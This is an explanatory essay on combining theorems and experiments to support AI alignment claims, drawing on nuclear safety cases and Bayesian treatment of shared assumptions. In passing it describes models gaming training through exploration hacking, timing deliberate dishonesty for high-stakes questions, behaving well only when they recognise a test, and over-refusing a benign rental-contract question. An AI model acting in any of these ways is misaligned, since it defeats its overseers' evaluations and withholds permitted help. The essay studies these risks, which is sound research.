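# Combining theory and experiment to support alignment claims that cannot be proved

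## Why alignment claims are rarely proved, and what other evidence can add

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. An *alignment claim* is a claim that a particular system will do so within stated limits. Nobody has proved a broad alignment claim about a modern language model. Researchers instead have weaker evidence from theorems about *formal models*, or simplified mathematical descriptions of a system, and from experiments on real systems, which cover only the situations somebody tried. Some researchers now combine the two, hoping that each will cover part of what the other misses. Whether this works depends largely on whether the theorems and the experiments would go wrong for the same reason.

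Suppose a company wants a language model to review plans before staff carry them out. The developer claims that, when asked whether a plan would cause harm, the model answers honestly in all but one case in ten thousand. This claim follows a form set out in May 2025 in the research agenda of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is honesty with a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance for error. The team chose honesty because a deceptive system could hide whatever else its overseers need to know, and because honesty is easier to define than most things people want from an AI.

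### Where a proof of the claim falls short

Proving that an AI system answers honestly requires a mathematical definition of honesty, which UK AISI lists among its open problems. One could require correct answers, but an honest system can be wrong. One could instead require that the system never assert what it believes to be false, but then the proof needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts far outside the conversation, and people disagree about the edge cases. A measurable proxy may track harm well enough until somebody optimises a system against it, after which it can stop tracking harm (Goodhart's law).

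There is some data on how often this step fails. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-English descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept their meaning, although such translators usually get the syntax right. A verifier working from a bad translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The percentages deserve little weight because the review rates the certainty of seven of its nine main findings as very low, as each rests on one or two narrow studies.

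Even if the specification is right, the theorem describes a formal model, and applying it to the real system requires a *bridging assumption* that the system resembles the model closely enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this correspondence among the criteria for judging formal evidence, along with the soundness of the proof. A critic quoted in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard program would run correctly according to its own design, but no guarantee about the landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program. For the honesty claim, a formal model might treat the AI as a player who always finds the best move and the human judge as someone who errs at random, though neither description is quite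 true.

The last gap is that a theorem may show that honest answers earn the most reward without showing that training will find them. Mathematicians can prove that kind of convergence when the quantity being minimised is *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck at a point that is lower only than those nearby. UK AISI notes that the available theory works "only if everything is convex", which is not the case for neural networks. A capable model might also practise *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding strategies that training would reward so that training never reinforces them. Even a theorem that did apply would still allow a small rate of failures, ε. Learning theory treats these failures as scattered at random across questions, but an advanced model might choose where they fall, so that its one dishonest answer in ten thousand always comes on the question with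 the highest stakes.

### Guarantees, and the argument over them

One response is to narrow these gaps until guarantees become possible. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be an upper bound on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a finite run shows how much of the space of possibilities the verifier has not covered.

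The case for seeking proofs is that testing can find failures but cannot establish that a whole class of them is absent. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. The paper also cites bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridges are an awkward example for proof, though, because engineers improved them with measured loads and material strengths as well as theory. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a drug without them is. RESI, a new institute whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, shares the premise about the limits of testing.

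Critics mostly attack the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one proposal that depends on modelling biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a proof can rest on a model that only specifies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. While the system runs, a monitor can watch for departures from the model and hand control to a simpler backup. Ammann adds that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are at least written down. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim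 that useful approximations of this kind are feasible, and another comment raised the question of how anyone would produce one for human psychology. That question looks the hardest to answer, because a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be sound but could not be used to prove anything about whether a chatbot manipulates people.

A proof of safety gives weaker assurance the longer the period it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%. In reply, Ammann accepts that guarantees may have to cover only short periods, after which someone must verify the system again or shut it down.

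Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, a British research funding agency, as director of a programme called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were gaining the needed skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million has moved to mathematical tools, that the first application will be cybersecurity, and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Ammann also observes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Making proofs easier to find therefore does not narrow the first two gaps.

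### Experiment and iteration

The large AI companies mostly work the other way. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described their strategy in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours as a mixture of training a good character into the model, having models help supervise one another as they get stronger, and watching closely for bad behaviour to stamp it out. Irving traces the optimism behind this strategy to Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who argued around 2018 that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well when scaled up.

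Testing provides evidence about the systems people use, and when it uncovers a failure, it gives enough detail for someone to fix it. Experiments also reveal things that theorists miss. For example, trials with human debaters exposed a weakness in *debate*, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer before a judge. Specialists also seem to prioritize empirical work. In the *Expert Survey* (2025) of research on AI reliability and security, practical evaluation and monitoring outranked theoretical work, and six of the ten most promising approaches concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. However, the survey scored promise as importance multiplied by tractability, so an approach could rank high because it is doable now, even if it could never support much confidence in a system stronger than today's.

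Irving worries about that step. He told 80,000 Hours that a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when the team then taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones would not make such a crude mistake. Irving granted that generalisation may improve with capability but thought the companies were relying on it too much, and mentioned a current model that had refused a question about a rental contract as though it were a cyberattack. Neither example is much evidence about a system more capable than people, but Irving's point is that no data from present systems comes from that range.

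### Theory and experiment together

The third position, taken in the UK AISI agenda, is that experiments on current models may be too weak to support sufficient safety, and full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. The agenda therefore proposes theorems about training methods, together with experiments that check whether the theorems apply to real models. It would combine these in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

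In 2026 members of that team and of Timaeus founded a nonprofit, first called Sequent and then Resolution, to pursue this at scale. Timaeus is a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI training. Irving is the nonprofit's chief scientist. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and hope to raise an initial $100–150 million, much of it for automated research. They describe their programme as a portfolio of bets, any or all of which could fail.

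The relevant kind of theorem is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method reaches a tolerably low rate of bad behaviour if given enough training, data and other resources, under stated assumptions. A developer cannot tell from a purely asymptotic result whether a particular training run was long enough, so that has to be measured. According to Resolution, such guarantees exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove them under assumptions about the training process, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can.

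The founding statement says that "our theories and proofs will be toy", and that a further experiment could therefore add confidence even after a formal proof. Theory and experiment screen out false progress in different ways, which matters more if AI systems are producing the research. The statement also says that a proof is worth "a thousand experiments". This comparison is about which research directions to pursue, and it may be fair there. But when a proof is used to support a claim about a deployed system, the support it gives is limited by its bridging assumption, and could be weaker than that from one well-designed experiment.

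What the combination has to reach is a system that does not exist yet. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there are at least three ways to study one:

- train and test the most advanced models available, as the companies do;
- run a small experiment designed to contain an obstacle that should appear later at full scale;
- write down a mathematical model of the future system and reason about it on paper.

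Experiments on frontier models, experiments on small-scale versions of an obstacle, and theoretical models each rely on a different assumption about how closely what is studied resembles the real case. Frontier models may differ in kind from later systems, a small-scale obstacle may be easier to overcome than the full-scale one, and a theoretical model may omit something that matters. Using all three is attractive because one assumption may hold where another fails.

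### What independent evidence adds, and what a shared assumption takes away

Arithmetic can make that attraction precise. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the developer of the plan-reviewing system has two *argument legs*, lines of support that could each be offered alone. The first is a theorem that a certain kind of training rewards honesty, together with checks that the training run met the theorem's conditions, and the second is a test campaign. An honest system would certainly do well on both the checks and the tests, while a dishonest system would do well on the checks one time in five and on the tests one time in four. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false, so the ratio is 5 for doing well on the checks and 4 for doing well on the tests.

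The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If passing the checks makes a dishonest system no more or less likely to pass the tests, it passes both one time in twenty, and the joint ratio is 5 × 4 = 20. Together, these two modest results move someone from even odds that the system is honest to 20 to 1, or about 95%.

Suppose that human judges supplied the rewards in training and also scored the tests. Both lines of evidence then depend on a *shared assumption*, that the judges can recognise a dishonest answer. Suppose also that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, whether or not the system is honest, and that if it is false, both results will look favourable. An honest system is still certain to produce two favourable results. A dishonest system can produce them by chance when the judges are competent (0.9 × 1/20 = 0.045), or because the judges cannot recognise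 dishonesty (0.1), for a total probability of 0.145. The joint ratio therefore falls from 20 to 1/0.145, about 6.9, and the probability that the system is honest falls to 87%.

More evidence of the same sort barely helps, because the second term stays at 0.1 however small the first becomes, so the ratio can never exceed 1/0.1 = 10. In general, if the shared assumption has a chance s of failing in this way, the ratio cannot exceed 1/s.

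| Evidence, starting from even odds | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent results (ratios 5 and 4) | 20 | 95.2% |
| The same two, with a shared assumption 10% likely to be false | 6.9 | 87.3% |
| A third result (ratio 10) added on the same assumption | 9.6 | 90.5% |
| Unlimited further results on the same assumption | 10 | 90.9% |
| The original two, after a check cuts the 10% to 1% | 16.8 | 94.4% |

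Going by the last row, a developer who can fund one more study would do better to test whether the judges can spot dishonesty than to commission a third result, even a strong one, that assumes they can.

It is also easy to correct for a shared assumption in the wrong way. Discounting each leg separately for the 10% turns the 5 into about 3.6 and the 4 into about 3.1. Their product is about 11, which is above the ceiling. Both legs share a single doubt, but multiplying the discounted ratios treats it as two independent doubts. Engineers face the same problem with redundant components. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two sensors each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, the pair fails at a rate of at most 1/n², provided the failures are independent. Heavy snow can blind both sensors at once, in which case the failures are not independent and the 1/n² bound may not hold.

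### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far the reasoning itself has been above suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what happens when it isn't. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability on condition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

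P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a safety argument derives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The first term comes to about 0.000001 and the second to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the derived figure. Sharpening the derivation to one in a billion would leave the answer at one in a thousand. In the paper's own, milder example both unknowns are one in a thousand, and a stated risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million.

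A 1% chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They admit that the risk given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and it matters just as much in the example above. If that risk is 0.1%, the total drops to about one in a hundred thousand.

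They divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. Calculation flaws are mistakes in the mathematics or the code, and a computer-checked proof helps greatly with these. It doesn't help with an inadequate model, and a false bridging assumption is a flaw of that kind. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

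A case from particle physics comes closer to alignment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists bounded the risk that it would create a destructive form of matter at two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it derived. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual gap when the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody could observe the outcome from a planet that had been destroyed, so we would find that the Earth had survived whether the risk was high or low. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still concluded that the risk was low, and put it even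 lower than the original estimate, at less than one in a trillion per year.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling probability estimate, but it is likely to raise a derived risk of one in a million, because almost any value that could replace it is higher. Adding a second argument that does not depend on the first reduces this doubt, since both would have to fail. Ord and colleagues commend an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider that was built this way. Its first argument is that any such holes would evaporate. If that were wrong, the holes could be dangerous only by shedding their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. And if that were wrong too, holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

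### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system passes all n tests it is given. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So passing all n tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the rate were higher, the system would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore bound the failure rate at about three in ten thousand. To support its claim of one in ten thousand, the developer would need 30,000 clean tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and say one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. "Probably" is about right, because a car with exactly that failure rate would finish a clean million miles 37% of the time. Bounding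 the rate at one per million miles with 95% confidence takes three million clean miles.

The bound holds only if the tests are representative of use. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* separates four claims that people draw from 10,000 clean tests: that no failure appeared, that the system passed the evaluation, that it will not fail in deployment, and that it cannot fail. The 3/n bound helps with the third by limiting how often failures will happen, but deployment can differ from the tests. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. An AI system might also recognise features peculiar to the test environment and behave well only there, so that an honest system and a dishonest one both pass. If there is a 10% chance that the tests are of this kind, and the odds that the system is honest start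 at 1 to 1, ten million clean results cannot raise those odds above 10 to 1.

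## Reactor protection software: proof and testing as two supports for one claim

British nuclear regulators encountered the limits of testing in the early 1990s, while deciding whether to license the Sizewell B power station. Either of the reactor's two protection systems can shut it down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary is simpler and hard-wired. The original safety plan allowed the primary system to fail on no more than one in 10,000 *demands*, the engineers' term for occasions when the reactor must shut down.

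Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted this based on the production process and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Engineers ran extensive tests representative of real operation only after the reactor was licensed. The results supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

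To be 99% confident that software fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands, testers need 4,602 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put the practical limit of testing at about one in 10,000. Flight-critical functions in airliners are required to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, testing for that would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 500,000 years.

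When no single kind of evidence is enough, assessors can combine two arguments, called legs, for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, report that the safety case for Sizewell B's reactor protection software did this. One leg concerned how the software was made, and the other evaluated the finished product. A British defence standard suggested pairing statistical testing with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The testing leg assumes that the test demands resemble real ones and that the *oracle*, which decides whether the program passed each test, is right. The proof leg assumes that the formal specification captures what the engineers need.

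If the tests alone leave 1% doubt about the claim, and the assessor has 1% doubt about the testing assumptions, Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound on the total doubt is about 2%. More failure-free tests can reduce only the first doubt. A proof might help with the second, since it does not depend on a sample of demands. Two arguments that each give 90% confidence would together give 99% if their doubts were independent, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely in practice.

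### How doubt about one leg spreads to the other

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out what the second leg adds in an idealised case. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities attached, from which one can calculate how learning one quantity should change beliefs about the rest. Theirs has six variables:

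- the program's true probability of failing on a demand;
- whether the formal specification is correct;
- whether the oracle is correct;
- whether the program passes verification against the specification;
- whether the tests turn up any failures;
- whether the assessor accepts the claim, here that the program fails on at most one demand in 1,000.

The verification result depends on the program and the specification, and the test results depend on the program and the oracle. The two legs would be fairly separate, except that a wrong specification makes a bad program more likely. It probably also makes a wrong oracle more likely, because a team that has misunderstood the requirements may build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

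Littlewood and Wright then assume, pessimistically, that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. With a correct oracle, a program whose failure probability is s passes all n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ.

One of their examples is simple enough to follow by hand. The assessor thinks the specification is 80% likely to be correct. The program has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and a 20% chance if it is wrong. An imperfect program fails on one demand in 1,000 on average, and has a 36.8% chance of being worse than that. Verification never passes an imperfect program against a correct specification. That leaves three ways to pass:

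- the specification is correct and the program is perfect (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40);
- the specification is wrong but the program happens to be perfect (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04);
- the specification is wrong and the program is imperfect (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

All the danger comes from the 0.16. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is, then 4,602 clean tests do nothing to reduce it, and the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.16 × 0.368 / 0.60, or about 9.8%. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests would have caught nearly all of the bad programs, and the doubt falls to 0.022%. The assessor has the same 20% doubt about the specification in both cases, but the doubt about the claim differs by a factor of more than 400 because of how far the oracle shares the specification's errors.

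The table shows the doubt that remains after a successful proof, 4,602 clean tests, or both, for various starting beliefs. The last two rows apply Littlewood and Wright's formula to variations on their example, which is in the row above those two.

| Starting beliefs about the specification and the oracle | Proof alone | Testing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 80% likely to be correct, tending to err together | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
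| Each 60% likely to be correct, tending to err together | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| Each 40% likely to be correct, tending to err together | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Specification 65%, oracle 50%, tending not to err together | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| The same, with unrelated errors | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| The same, tending to err together | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

Littlewood and Wright's main positive result is a fall in doubt from 12% to 4.5%, in what they call a "reasonably plausible example". But the example oddly assumes that the oracle is 71% likely to be right if the specification is wrong, and only 38% likely if the specification is correct. Reversing that association, and changing nothing else, leaves a doubt of 9.1%. Littlewood and Wright expect the oracle and the specification to tend to err together, and in the examples where they do, the second leg removes between a twentieth and about a quarter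 of the doubt. That may still be worthwhile, but it is a modest reduction for the effort of a formal proof.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched for starting beliefs under which good news should lower an assessor's confidence, and they found some. In one case, an assessor begins 99.6% confident that the program meets the one-in-1,000 claim. After the program passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence should drop to 67%.

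This happens because the assessor expected the tests to find failures. The starting beliefs imply that the program almost certainly has faults and fails about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is low enough for the claim, but 17,921 tests should have produced about seven failures. If the oracle works, the chance of seeing none is only about 0.7%. The assessor had put the probability of a broken oracle at 0.6%, and a broken oracle would produce a clean record every time. After the clean tests, a working oracle and a broken one are therefore almost equally likely. The assessor also believes that a broken oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a bad program, so the clean record also makes the assessor more suspicious of the program.

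A successful proof can lower confidence in the same way. If nearly every real program has some fault, nearly every program should fail verification against a correct specification, so a pass suggests the specification is wrong. In another of their examples, a successful proof lowers confidence from 99.97% to 77%.

Two legs can each raise confidence alone, yet together raise it less than one of them would. An assessor starts at 80% confidence. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together would raise it only to 96.7%. Someone who had already seen the tests should therefore become less confident on learning that the proof had succeeded, because the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. Redundant hardware is different, because adding a second channel that can shut a reactor down on its own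 never makes a failure to shut down more likely.

It is not clear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search. They say that some of the beliefs look unrealistic and that their results are neutral on whether real experts would hold them. Their pessimistic assumptions also exaggerate the effect, since a real oracle with a defect would probably still detect some failures. They could not find a case where clean tests lowered confidence after a proof had raised it. For tests, the problem disappears if the claim is that the program is *perfect*, meaning that it never fails. A perfect program passes every test whether or not the oracle works, so a clean run can only raise the probability of perfection.

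### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

The intuition behind two-legged arguments is known in philosophy of science as the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence gives a hypothesis stronger support. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that the thesis has exceptions.

In their model, an instrument reports on some testable consequence of a hypothesis. With probability r the instrument is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it works like a random device and gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the facts are. Suppose a scientist has one positive report and can get a second about the same consequence, from the same instrument or from a new one. Two instruments give stronger confirmation only if

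1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

If a and r are both 0.2, the left side is −0.28, and it is better to use the same instrument again. A random instrument would rarely give a positive report, so two positive reports from the same instrument are good evidence that it is not random. A new instrument would start without that evidence.

In Bovens and Hartmann's more striking counterexample, one instrument reports on two different consequences of a hypothesis. Both reports are positive, but the second lowers confidence in the hypothesis. This can happen if the scientist already doubted the instrument, a faulty instrument would probably give positive reports, and neither consequence was very likely even if the hypothesis were true. As with the broken oracle, a second positive report then seems more likely to come from a faulty instrument than from a second unlikely consequence turning out to be true.

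A third result concerns cases where a scientist trusts an instrument because some theory implies that it works. This extra trust always strengthens the support that a positive report gives a hypothesis if the theory is independent of the hypothesis, but it can weaken that support if the two tend to be true together, as when both belong to a larger theory. This is a reason to be careful when alignment researchers use one theory to argue both that a system is honest and that their test for honesty works.

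The main reply is that Bovens and Hartmann chose an unusual kind of fault. A badly calibrated thermometer, for example, errs in the same direction each time rather than giving random readings. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) rebuilds the model with faulty sources that are consistently biased. In that version, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than two that share all their faults. Exceptions return when the sources are only partially independent, but only if they are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. One could reasonably say that nobody should rely on such sources.

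Claveau and Grenier overturned that defence in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* by putting different testable consequences back into the model and finding exceptions among good sources too. In one case the source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence holds a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Belief in the hypothesis starts at 50% and rises to 79% after one positive report. A second positive report, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%, whereas asking the source about the first consequence again would have left it at 79%. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports is 8% at the start, 39% after the first report and 67% after the second. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

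Others think the thesis holds more widely. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, let reliable instruments make occasional random errors as well, and found a considerably smaller range of exceptions to the thesis. Landes (2018), in *Variety of Evidence*, measured variety by entropy, which is how spread out probabilities are, and found that the thesis held in many, but not all, of the resulting models.

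These disagreements matter less for engineering than they might seem to, because evidence can vary in two ways. Its sources can have different possible faults, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. When Claveau and Grenier compared the extremes, sources with entirely separate faults always did better than sources with entirely shared ones. The cases where more variety did not help came from testing different consequences. So an assessor choosing a second leg should first ask what could make each leg wrong. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the same misunderstood requirement can invalidate both a proof and a test campaign, even though the two look very different.

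### From a confident claim to a failure probability

Even when proof and testing have made an expert fairly sure that a system rarely fails, whoever assesses the whole plant still needs a single number for the calculation. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at Sizewell B went roughly like this: we are reasonably confident that the failure probability is no worse than one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 is cautious enough to treat as true. They set out to discover when such reasoning is legitimate.

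Let the expert be 1 − x sure that the failure probability is below y, and willing to say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this puts the failure probability right at y if the expert is correct, and at 1 if not, so that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is Ord and colleagues' calculation for flawed arguments, with the risk given a flaw set to its maximum. If x = 0.0009 and y = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0009 + 0.0001 − 0.00000009 = 0.00099991, just under one in 1,000. So an expert who wants to treat one in 1,000 as true must be 99.91% sure of one in 10,000. At 99% confidence, which most people would call high, the bound is about one in 100, ten times the target. In practice x is usually much larger than y, so here too, lowering the derived figure y barely changes the bound.

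Bishop and colleagues admit that the bound is too conservative to be much use alone, but a little testing improves it quickly. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 starts with a bound of 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to 0.00057. It falls so fast because the worst case relied on a system that always fails, which a single success rules out. But this calculation also assumes a perfect oracle and representative demands, so it leaves out the doubts that caused the problems in Littlewood and Wright's network.

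Further tests without failures bring the bound closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert hasn't said how probability is spread over smaller values. The limit goes away if the expert gives even a small probability to the system having no faults. With enough failure-free running, that possibility comes to dominate and the bound falls towards zero. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts would be more comfortable making this kind of judgement. An engineer may have good reason to think that a very simple, formally verified program has no faults, but it is much harder to explain why a complicated program that certainly has faults should fail only once in a billion hours.

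### Multiplying a failure rate by a chance of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby used the probability of perfection to assess systems like Sizewell B's, in which a simple channel B backs up a more complicated channel A. Testing can give a failure rate for A. For B, an assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

The failure rate of a pair of channels is usually not the product of their separate failure rates, because the same demands may be hard for both, even if separate teams write the two programs. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But if one channel has failed, the demand must have been hard, so the other has a one in ten chance of failing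 too. The pair therefore fails on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times the product. Experiments with separately developed software have confirmed that its failures are not independent.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing B's failure rate with its chance of imperfection. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. They assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so B gets no credit for working most of the time. If A fails on a proportion pA of demands, and B has a probability pB of being imperfect, then

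P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The last step is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, that demand was probably hard, but once we know the two probabilities, the failure gives us no evidence about whether B has a flaw somewhere.

Of course, nobody does know them. An assessor has only beliefs about pA and pB, and those beliefs may be connected. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so begin to doubt B as well. The average of pA × pB is then larger than the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to set aside a probability C that some shared fault ruins both channels, and to treat the rest of the assessor's doubts as independent:

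P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB are now the assessor's average estimates when there is no such fault. Their illustrative figures are one in 1,000 for pA, one in 100 for pB and one in 100,000 for C. The total is about two in 100,000, half of it from C. If the developers improve both channels until pA and pB are each one in 10,000, the product drops to one in 100 million, but the total is still about one in 100,000. Like the ceiling on evidence that rests on a shared assumption, C limits what any improvement to the separate parts can achieve. In British civil nuclear work, guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than one in 100,000 for shared faults.

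Shared faults of this kind do occur. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier had a fault that blocked its commands. An independent device could detect low fuel, but its signal had no effect on the warning system unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which appeared in the requirements for more than one component. They recommend that a monitor check safety properties of the whole system, such as the amount of fuel in each tank, and not just whether each component meets its own requirements.

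*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids having to choose C. Littlewood and Rushby state its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure that pB is, then the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the pair's failure rate is below one in 100 million. The doubts need not be independent, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one of the two claims is. Bishop and colleagues' bound can convert this confidence into a failure probability, but the remaining 15% doubt then allows a failure on 15% of demands, however low the claimed failure rate is.

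The weakest input is probably pB. Littlewood and Rushby write that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they chose one in 100 to be very conservative. They hope a consensus will develop, and point to the good record of aircraft software built to the strictest standards. That record is better evidence for a simple program with a well-understood job than for an unfamiliar kind of system.

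### What an AI developer can borrow from this

The analysis of shared doubt applies to AI almost unchanged. If a plan-reviewing system is supposed to answer honestly, the specification is the theorem's definition of honesty, and the oracle is whoever scores the answers in testing. Both can be wrong in the same way, for instance by counting an answer as honest if a careful human finds it convincing.

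AI developers should also be suspicious of perfect scores. Judging whether a reactor system should have shut down in a simulation is fairly easy. Judging whether an answer was honest is much harder, so a blind oracle is more likely than the 0.6% in Littlewood and Wright's example. If everyone expects a language model to give a few dishonest answers in 10,000 and the evaluators find none, developers should check the scoring first. Bovens and Hartmann describe how archaeologists could calibrate a dating technique by trying it on objects with the date carved into them. Developers can similarly mix in answers they know to be dishonest and count how many the evaluators catch.

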